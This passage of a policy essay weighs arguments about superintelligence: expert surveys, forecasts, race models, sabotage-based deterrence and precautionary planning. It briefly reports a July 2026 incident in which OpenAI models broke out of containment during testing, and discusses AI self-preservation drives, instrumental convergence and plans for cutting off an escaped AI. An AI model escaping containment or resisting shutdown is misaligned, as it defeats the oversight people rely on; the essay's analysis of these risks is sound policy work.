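A company can profit from a true claim. Its financial interest is a good reason for officials to have someone independent check the claim, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is far away.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an alternative future in which AI is a "normal" technology, something like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

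Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organizations. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy a regulator. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are most dangerous, which would give people time to find faults in small deployments before large ones.

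They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A system can be very clever and still have no access to a bank account or a power station. People can therefore use familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted permissions to limit what an AI system can do, without first proving that its goals are good.

Their policies aim for resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They recommend reporting requirements for AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and help for defenders who use AI to find flaws in software. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of confining powerful models to a few trusted developers, because it concentrates power and means that one failure could affect everyone. They prefer competition and openly available models.

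Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government that rejects their forecast can still adopt much of their programme. An incident-reporting system, for example, is useful whether or not they are right. But a developer cannot recall an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous, so to set policy on open release, a government has to decide whether it believes their forecast.

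The July 2026 break-out at OpenAI shows a limit of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It happened during testing, so slow adoption offered no protection. They could fairly reply that the incident was a failure of containment and monitoring, which are the sort of controls they want to strengthen. But a small deployment is a safe way to find faults only if the system stays inside it.

### What surveys of researchers show

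Critics of AGI talk often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, conducted for the report that contains Brooks's chapter (AAAI, 2025). The 475 respondents came from the society's community. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

Salvaggio reports that, in answer to one question, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The headline of his article is that most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent, but the question did not mention a date. Someone who expected a new method next year and AGI the year after could also have answered "very unlikely".

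The question also was not about whether AGI is feasible, as RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) observes. On how to reach AGI, the same article reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough, and over 60% thought human-level reasoning requires combining them with systems that follow explicit logical rules. The AAAI report's chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to building agents that perform at human level or beyond.

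The 76% may also represent fewer people than it seems to, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Reasoning drew 55% of them, hype 36% and AI with bodies 31%. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, about 110 to 200 people doubted that scaling would work.

A much larger survey suggests that researchers worry mostly about other things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in the summer of 2024. When asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). The paper concludes that researchers tend to see AI as what Narayanan and Kapoor call "normal technology".

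That conclusion goes a little too far, because a question about somebody's single greatest worry measures only what is foremost in their mind. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of the same researchers said AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. Many of them evidently resemble Ruth, the invented engineer in the first section, who accepts that the machine is possible but worries about something else. The survey's response rate was also under 8%, and the answers are now more than two years old.

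Surveys that let experts answer "never" come closer to measuring belief in feasibility. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 about a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only 4.1% said the chance of one existing would never reach 50%, and 16.5% said it would never reach 90%. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The questions and respondents differed too much for these results to show a trend, and many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had attended a conference on AGI that the two men hosted.

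### Forecasts in 2026, and arguments that results have overtaken

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports more recent expert opinion. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding because it requires a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

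Others expect it much sooner. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) estimated that the length of tasks that AI systems can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. In July 2026, the community forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032.

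Prominent sceptics remain. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes LeCun calling large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed some people's claims that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, was AGI. LeCun is objecting to one method and Marcus to one product, so neither objection implies that nobody can build a superintelligence.

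Critics who relied in 2025 on what AI systems could not do need new examples. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel found systems struggling with long-term planning and unable to learn continuously. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. These are largely software tasks, and finishing one is not the same as running a project for a year, but the general claim that AI systems cannot plan is out of date.

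So has O'Shaughnessy's statement that they cannot cope with the unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions.

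Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This result seems to count against the prediction, though the study is a preprint and giving to charity may not count as acting against one's interest.

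Their argument about slow adoption has held up better. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Continuous learning may also remain a problem, since neither METR's tasks nor ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system keeps what it learned last month.

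The 76% in the AAAI survey is harder to judge because developers have changed how they train models as well as making them larger. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, respondents could say that scaling alone had not produced it. Overall, though, experts seem to underestimate progress more often than they overestimate it. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

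### Why experts disagree

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is much of the way to superintelligence. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

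Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. These beliefs concern danger more than feasibility, so two people could agree on when AGI will arrive and still fall into opposite clusters.

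Experts who knew little about AI safety research were more likely to see AI as a tool. Only 15% of experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" well agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term covers Russell's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on.

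Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some scepticism better than disagreement does. His data fit that explanation, but also others. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and someone who thinks the field is confused has little reason to learn its vocabulary. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Field's sample was small, about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme he had attended himself.

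Each participant read one short text, which was a warning about AI, a warning about another technology, or a neutral news story. Opinions barely changed, and a few pages of argument did not resolve the disagreement among these experts.

Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and they must include many who doubt that AGI is near. Their concern is hard to explain for critics who attribute it to hype.

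### Testing the claim of distraction

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords similarly called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

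Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style, so that the groups' texts would differ only in subject.

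Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Capability ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, whereas the distraction hypothesis implies that ratings for these harms should have fallen. The second increase could easily be due to chance.

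One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some false positives. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction, well within what chance could produce. In every group, participants still thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

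This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, because the participants answered straight after reading, and weaker still about governments. Someone filling in a questionnaire can raise both ratings, but a hypothetical regulator with twenty investigators cannot assign ten of them to loss of control without taking ten off discrimination complaints, unless the legislature pays for more staff. It might well do so, since fear of a danger can also lead to a larger total budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, and regards funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

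The White House commitments that O'Shaughnessy describes are better evidence, because they show what a government obtained. But they do not show what, if anything, the companies would have conceded about existing products if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. A stronger test would compare how an agency's staff and spending changed after its government took up superintelligence with how they changed over the same period at a similar agency whose government did not.

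## The view that rivalry decides what is noticed and prepared for

A government that comes to believe superintelligence is possible might hire testers and write emergency plans. It might also decide to build superintelligence before its rivals do. Some critics of AI competition expect governments to race in this way, because they think competitors watch one another's capability more closely than their own safety. If they are right, belief in superintelligence could speed up development and leave less time to prepare.

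The 2023 *Nature* editorial mentioned in the previous section makes a version of this argument. It holds that the idea of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for control of it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation (passage reprinted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*). The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. In June 2026 he thought the only limits on either were financial and physical.

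### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model that several later papers extend. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

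Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so when µ is high, the more capable team usually wins however reckless the other is. When µ is low, a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

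Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, µ is 2, and e is 1. How much safety they choose depends on what they know.

If neither team knows either team's capability, each sees an even chance of winning. The equilibrium level of safety is µ/2e, up to a maximum of 1, which in this example means that both teams take full precautions. A small cut in safety would improve a team's odds of winning, but the gain would be no larger than the loss from a greater chance of disaster. The stronger team therefore wins, with zero risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but did not know how hard AI was or which approach would work.

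If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e). The stronger team chooses 0.6 and the weaker one 0.45, so the stronger team wins by 0.6 to 0.45 and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Strong teams take more precautions in this case because they will probably win anyway.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to stop the other team from overtaking it. If the leader again chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.6, and the weaker team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. The weaker team would do so, because at this level of enmity it prefers even a small chance of its own success to the leader's success. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to the gap in capability divided by e, which is 0.3. The leader's score is then 0.9, which the weaker team could not beat even with no precautions, and the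 chance of disaster is now 70%.

Knowing the rival's capability can also reduce the danger. If the weaker team's capability were 0.1 instead of 0.9, the leader could see that it was in no danger of losing and would take full precautions. The risk would fall from 40% to zero. When e is 1, this knowledge raises the danger if the weaker team has more than half the leader's capability and lowers it if the team has less. If e were 0.5, the dividing line for this leader would be two-thirds.

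The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average risk over all possible pairs of teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest under complete ignorance in every row. Knowing the rival's capability raises the average risk in the first and third rows but lowers it in the last, where enmity is moderate and recklessness matters more. Extra teams usually increase the risk. With five teams and the values in the first row, the risks under the three conditions are 60%, 67% and 67%.

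When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead and the enmity between the teams. A lead of 0.3 produces a 70% risk whether the leader's capability is 0.5 or 1.9. This is an extreme version of the claim that competitors watch each other instead of their own safety. But nobody has measured c, e or µ for a real developer, so the percentages show how the parts of the model interact and don't estimate the actual chance of a disaster.

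### What changes when the assumptions do

Every team in the model already believes that the first powerful AI will transform the world. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because the technology would change the balance of power so much that losing would be very harmful. Few states would cut many corners to get a slightly better fighter jet, but two governments that come to believe in superintelligence could behave like bitter enemies in the model even if they dislike each other no more than before.

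Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, through a number m that they call decisiveness. If one team's score is 0.3 higher than the other's, it wins 57% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 10. Teams have less reason to cut corners when m is low, because doing so improves their chances only slightly. In their simulation, with enmity at 0.9, making capabilities public increased the risk when m was above about 6 and reduced it when m was lower.

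They suggest that states that expect progress to be fast and certain will assume a high m. Hype about imminent breakthroughs could then lead states to take risks that the technology's actual progress does not justify. So belief that superintelligence is near could be dangerous in a race even if it is wrong.

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each team takes fewer precautions, because its own precautions protect it less. That version seems more realistic after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out during testing.

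The teams also choose once and cannot respond to each other's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms instead choose their speed at every moment, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk appears once the more advanced firm's capability passes what current safety work can handle. Equally advanced firms may both pause if they are only slightly past that point, but they race if they are far past it. A greater hazard and faster progress on safety both make pausing more likely. In this model, believing the technology is dangerous makes firms more likely to pause, while believing only that it is valuable gives them a reason to hurry.

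Secrecy has a different effect when rivals can slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a firm that cannot see whether its rival has paused has less reason to pause itself. The "curse" of information in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore depends partly on the assumption that teams can use what they learn only to adjust their own precautions.

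*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, more pessimistically, that players may race however large the catastrophe would be, because dropping out does not protect a player from a disaster that a rival can cause alone. The two papers seem to disagree mainly about whether one competitor's pause would lead the other to pause. If it would, fear of disaster can slow both of them; otherwise, each may be frightened and still see no point in stopping.

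Some policies work by reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the Armstrong model to a promise by AI firms to share extremely large profits. A firm that would receive part of a rival's profits loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to skimp on safety.

### The case for winning first

People who want their own side to win usually accept that superintelligence is feasible and may be near. They mainly fear that a rival might control it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance" and the West does not.

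The best version of their argument begins with the claim that somebody will build superintelligence even if careful developers refuse to. Whoever builds it first would gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate the world. A rival might take fewer precautions, or use the machine to impose its own rule. So a careful country that holds back would leave the most important decisions to a careless or hostile one.

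*Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some support. If the leader in the example raised its capability from 1.2 to 1.9 while its rival stayed at 0.9, it could take full precautions and still win, and the risk would fall from 70% to zero. A long lead would help it prepare by giving it time to test its system, bring in outside experts and delay release if something looked wrong.

An invented example shows how the argument could succeed. Suppose a careful country that goes slowly has a 40% chance of winning, and would cause a disaster 10% of the time if it won. Its careless rival would cause one 50% of the time if it won instead. The overall risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%. If the careful country races, its chance of winning rises to 80%, but its own risk of causing a disaster doubles to 20%. Racing therefore lowers the overall risk to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%.

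But this assumes that the rival does not react. If the rival also speeds up, the careful country's chance of winning might rise only to 60%, with a 30% risk of disaster if the careful country wins and a 70% risk if its rival does. The overall risk would be 46%, higher than if the careful country had never raced.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) concentrates on this reaction. It describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does. It argues that supporters may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The dilemma also disappears if a government would rather both sides went slowly than race alone. Racing is then its best choice only if it expects the rival to race, so the choice depends on what it believes about the rival's intentions.

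A less careful rival can also make a careful country less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, which they infer from the greater care democracies take to avoid casualties in war. But in their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy. A democracy that wins may therefore be less careful than the people who wanted it to win had hoped.

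A large lead may not be stable either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may use a risky technology before it has caught up with the leader. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will wait until it has caught up.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, a rival has a strong motive to attack before the leader finishes. A machine powerful enough to defeat every army would also cause a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* adds that even if a democracy won the race, a single coup or corrupt official might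 turn the country into a tyranny.

Others doubt that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing depends on several premises that people rarely examine separately, starting with the claim that an AI system could give one superpower such an advantage. Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* recommends the work of the China analyst Dan Wang, who expects others to follow closely behind whoever gets there first. If he is right, winning matters less, and the winner is unlikely to have the long lead that was supposed to allow time for extra precautions.

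The argument for racing is therefore strongest when the leader is well ahead and could use its lead for safety. It is much weaker when the competitors are close, although that is when the fear of losing is greatest.

### How talk of a race can start one

The race narrative is the claim that AI development is a contest between states or firms that one side must win. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separate the risks of this narrative from those of an actual race. They accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as competition between companies for a small number of researchers and China's announcement of ambitious national goals. But how people describe the competition can add to the danger.

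In a hypothetical case, two governments would each prefer to develop AI slowly, as long as the other does too. A minister in the first country says in a speech that the country must win the race to superintelligence. Officials in the second country cannot tell whether this is a slogan or a plan, so they start an emergency programme as a precaution. The first government now has evidence that it is in a race. Both are worse off, although neither wanted a race or lied about its intentions.

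By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because it could become self-fulfilling. He was objecting to the idea of a single decisive prize, which is compatible with American and Chinese companies competing hard. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly distinguishes a race, which has a finish line, from military AI, where dangerous capabilities keep accumulating and competitors quickly copy one another's discoveries.

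The narrative can also stop governments from preparing. Lawfare reports that supporters of a moratorium on American state AI laws argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow the country down against China. The argument concerned legal powers, which are part of preparedness, and supporters could make it without showing that the laws were bad at preventing harm. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that the cold war comparison comes largely from securitization, which means treating an issue as a threat to national security. Officials and commentators see AI's military uses as vital, so they judge ordinary questions about AI by how the answers would affect the rivalry.

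Secrecy makes this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, and outsiders cannot help settle the disagreement if they cannot see the evidence.

How much talk of a race contributes to rivalry is hard to tell, because people talk most about a race when competitors really are moving fast. A government would watch foreign chips and models even if nobody had ever used the word "race". Transformer reports that technology companies promote the narrative in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, which shows that they expect to benefit from it but not that they created the rivalry. The critics have a stronger case when they ask for accurate estimates of the rival. In the Armstrong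 model, a leader that knows its rival is far behind can take full precautions, but it may take needless risks if it overestimates the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the US Air Force, which by 1957 wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in developing long-range missiles.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They agree with supporters of racing that a state which controlled superintelligence might dominate the world, but they also agree with the critics that trying to do so would be disastrous. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that comes close to controlling it.

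"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack the other. If the United States seemed about to build superintelligence, China would have reason to fear that the Americans might lose control of it or use it against China. Chinese leaders would therefore try to disable the project, and American leaders would do the same to a Chinese one. Knowing this, neither side could expect to finish its own project.

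The argument depends on sabotage being easier than protection. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could begin with espionage, then secretly tamper with training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at it. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

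They consider the main alternatives worse. They argue that leaving development unrestricted would give terrorists access to dangerous systems. A voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and nobody could check that the other side had stopped. A secret American project to build superintelligence would be visible from satellites and invite an attack.

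Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that officials in an AI race could accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

MAIM would require a good deal of preparation. States would have to agree on what each level of attack means, build large data centres away from cities, track advanced chips, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack data centres that only run chatbots. Under MAIM, a state that learns its rival is close can threaten to stop it, and may use that threat to demand inspections, whereas a team in *Racing to the Precipice* can only cut its own precautions.

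The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* raises this danger and adds that the standoff would become unstable if cyberattacks stopped working. A government that could no longer damage a project through computer networks would have to choose between accepting it and bombing it. MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would see. MAIM threatens an attack on a project still under way, and the two sides may disagree about whether that project is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that setting thresholds for what counts as dangerous is a hard problem with no purely technical solution.

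Another difficulty is that covert sabotage may not deter a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps disguise an attack and lowers the risk of retaliation. But a government that blames its own engineers for a failed run will probably try again.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

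MAIM also works only if governments on both sides believe that superintelligence is feasible. Officials who think it impossible would not look for a foreign project to build it. They might let one of their own companies begin a training run that a rival had secretly decided to stop, because they would not understand why anyone would attack a data centre to stop it.

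## The view that preparation need not wait for agreement

Governments prepare for many dangers without first settling whether or when they will happen. A health ministry can stockpile masks without knowing which virus will cause the next pandemic, and a city can raise its flood walls while its engineers argue about the odds of a flood. Some writers want officials to treat superintelligence the same way. Officials would only have to judge whether the chance that someone can build it is large enough to justify a particular precaution.

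The Dispatch commentary *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also posted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, states that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible, or whether people could control it. It argues that this uncertainty "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions against the worst outcomes.

About 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), they disagreed about timelines and terminology but broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning. That conclusion needs an argument, because people who are unsure about a danger must also be unsure whether money spent preparing for it will be wasted.

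### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability of the danger over some period and L the loss it would cause (in an earlier section, L stood for lead time). Let e be the share of the loss that preparation would avert, and C the cost of preparing. A government that does nothing expects to lose p × L. A government that prepares pays C for certain and expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L. Preparing is better on average if C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

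p × e × L > C

Suppose a programme costs 1, the loss would be 100, and preparation would avert 30% of it. The government should prepare if the probability of the loss, p, is above 1 ÷ (0.3 × 100), or about 3.3%. An official who puts p at 5% expects the programme to avert a loss of 1.5, and one who puts it at 60% expects it to avert 18. Both amounts exceed the programme's cost, so both officials should vote for it even though they disagree widely about the danger.

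Cass-Beggs and da Mota also use a figure of 5% in *AI National Security Scenarios*. They argue that a government would be irresponsible to have no plans for AGI or superintelligence even if there were only a 5% chance of it appearing within five years. But their figure is the chance that the technology arrives, whereas p is the chance that it does harm. An official who accepts the 5% figure and thinks the technology's arrival would lead to disaster one time in five should put p at 1%, which is too low to justify the programme if L is 100. Cass-Beggs and da Mota could reply that 100 is far too small a loss. If L is 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.33%, and a p of 1% is well above it.

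The hardest number to estimate is e, because nobody has tried an emergency plan against a superintelligence. If e is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is still 0.3 and the threshold does not change. If the plan is equally likely to avert 30% of the loss or none of it, the average is 0.15 and the threshold doubles to 6.7%. An official who puts p at 5% should then reject the full programme.

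She might still pay for a trial exercise. Suppose one costing 0.1 would show whether the plan works. Half the time the plan would work, and the government would go ahead and gain 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Otherwise it would drop the plan and gain nothing. The average gain is 0.25, more than the exercise costs.

Side effects also change the threshold. If the programme delays useful products at a cost of 1, its total cost is 2 and the threshold is again 6.7%. If instead it brings benefits worth 0.7 even if the danger never appears, perhaps by catching ordinary software faults, its net cost is 0.3 and the threshold is 1%. Once these benefits reach 1, the programme is worth having whatever the value of p.

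Preparation can also change p. If a government set up a secret laboratory to study superintelligence, a rival might mistake it for a project to build one. If the rival's reaction raised p from 5% to 6%, the first government would expect to lose 1 + 0.06 × 70 = 5.2, compared with 5 if it had done nothing.

### Planning for several futures

Officials who cannot agree on p can use scenario planning, which means working out what a government would need in each of several possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five AI scenarios that officials can use to stress-test their policies. The oil company Shell and the UN's climate panel have long done something similar. Like them, the Centre began by listing the forces that might shape events, and it found 25.

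Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenarios come from a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The roughly 30 participants included security officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The organizers combined five possible rates of progress up to 2030 with two answers to whether people can reliably control AI systems and three to how many developers lead the field, which makes 30 combinations.

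They chose five scenarios for discussion. In the mildest, AI progress stalls, but existing systems spread through the economy and criminals use them too. In the next, AI surpasses people at many tasks without reaching AGI, and experts cannot tell whether progress is about to level off or explode. The other three involve superintelligence, controlled in one by several rivals, in another by a single company or state, and in the third by nobody.

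A policy that helps in all five scenarios can be justified without predicting which one will occur. But choosing the scenarios requires some judgment about what deserves attention. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them. They also included two in which people control a superintelligence, although they think such control highly unlikely, because some companies and officials are counting on it. This is a good way to find gaps in a plan, but the fact that three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030 does not mean that it has a 60% chance of happening.

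### Measures that suit most forecasts

Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a policy "no regrets" if it would probably help in most or all of their scenarios. In the terms used above, the side benefits of such a policy cover most or all of its cost.

Testing capacity is probably the clearest case. A government with its own testers can check whether a model helps criminals break into networks, which matters even if AI progress stops. If progress continues, the same testers could notice a system becoming hard to control. Participants in the Capitol meeting said the American government would not deploy a weapon it did not understand, and suggested applying the same standard to advanced AI in national security.

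Incident reporting lets one organization learn from another's accident. Participants in the Ottawa workshop suggested copying aviation, where crews report near misses as well as crashes. The Federation of American Scientists adds that companies need secure channels to report worrying behaviour without fear of unclear or punitive responses. Such channels would encourage candour, though they could also shield a careless company from a deserved penalty.

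Emergency plans can likewise cover several dangers at once. The federation proposes regular war games and a coordination centre modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. The centre would combine intelligence with planning across agencies but would not direct AI development. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want copies of essential knowledge kept where they would survive an internet shutdown. The copies would be useful both after a large cyberattack and after a decision to cut off an escaped AI system.

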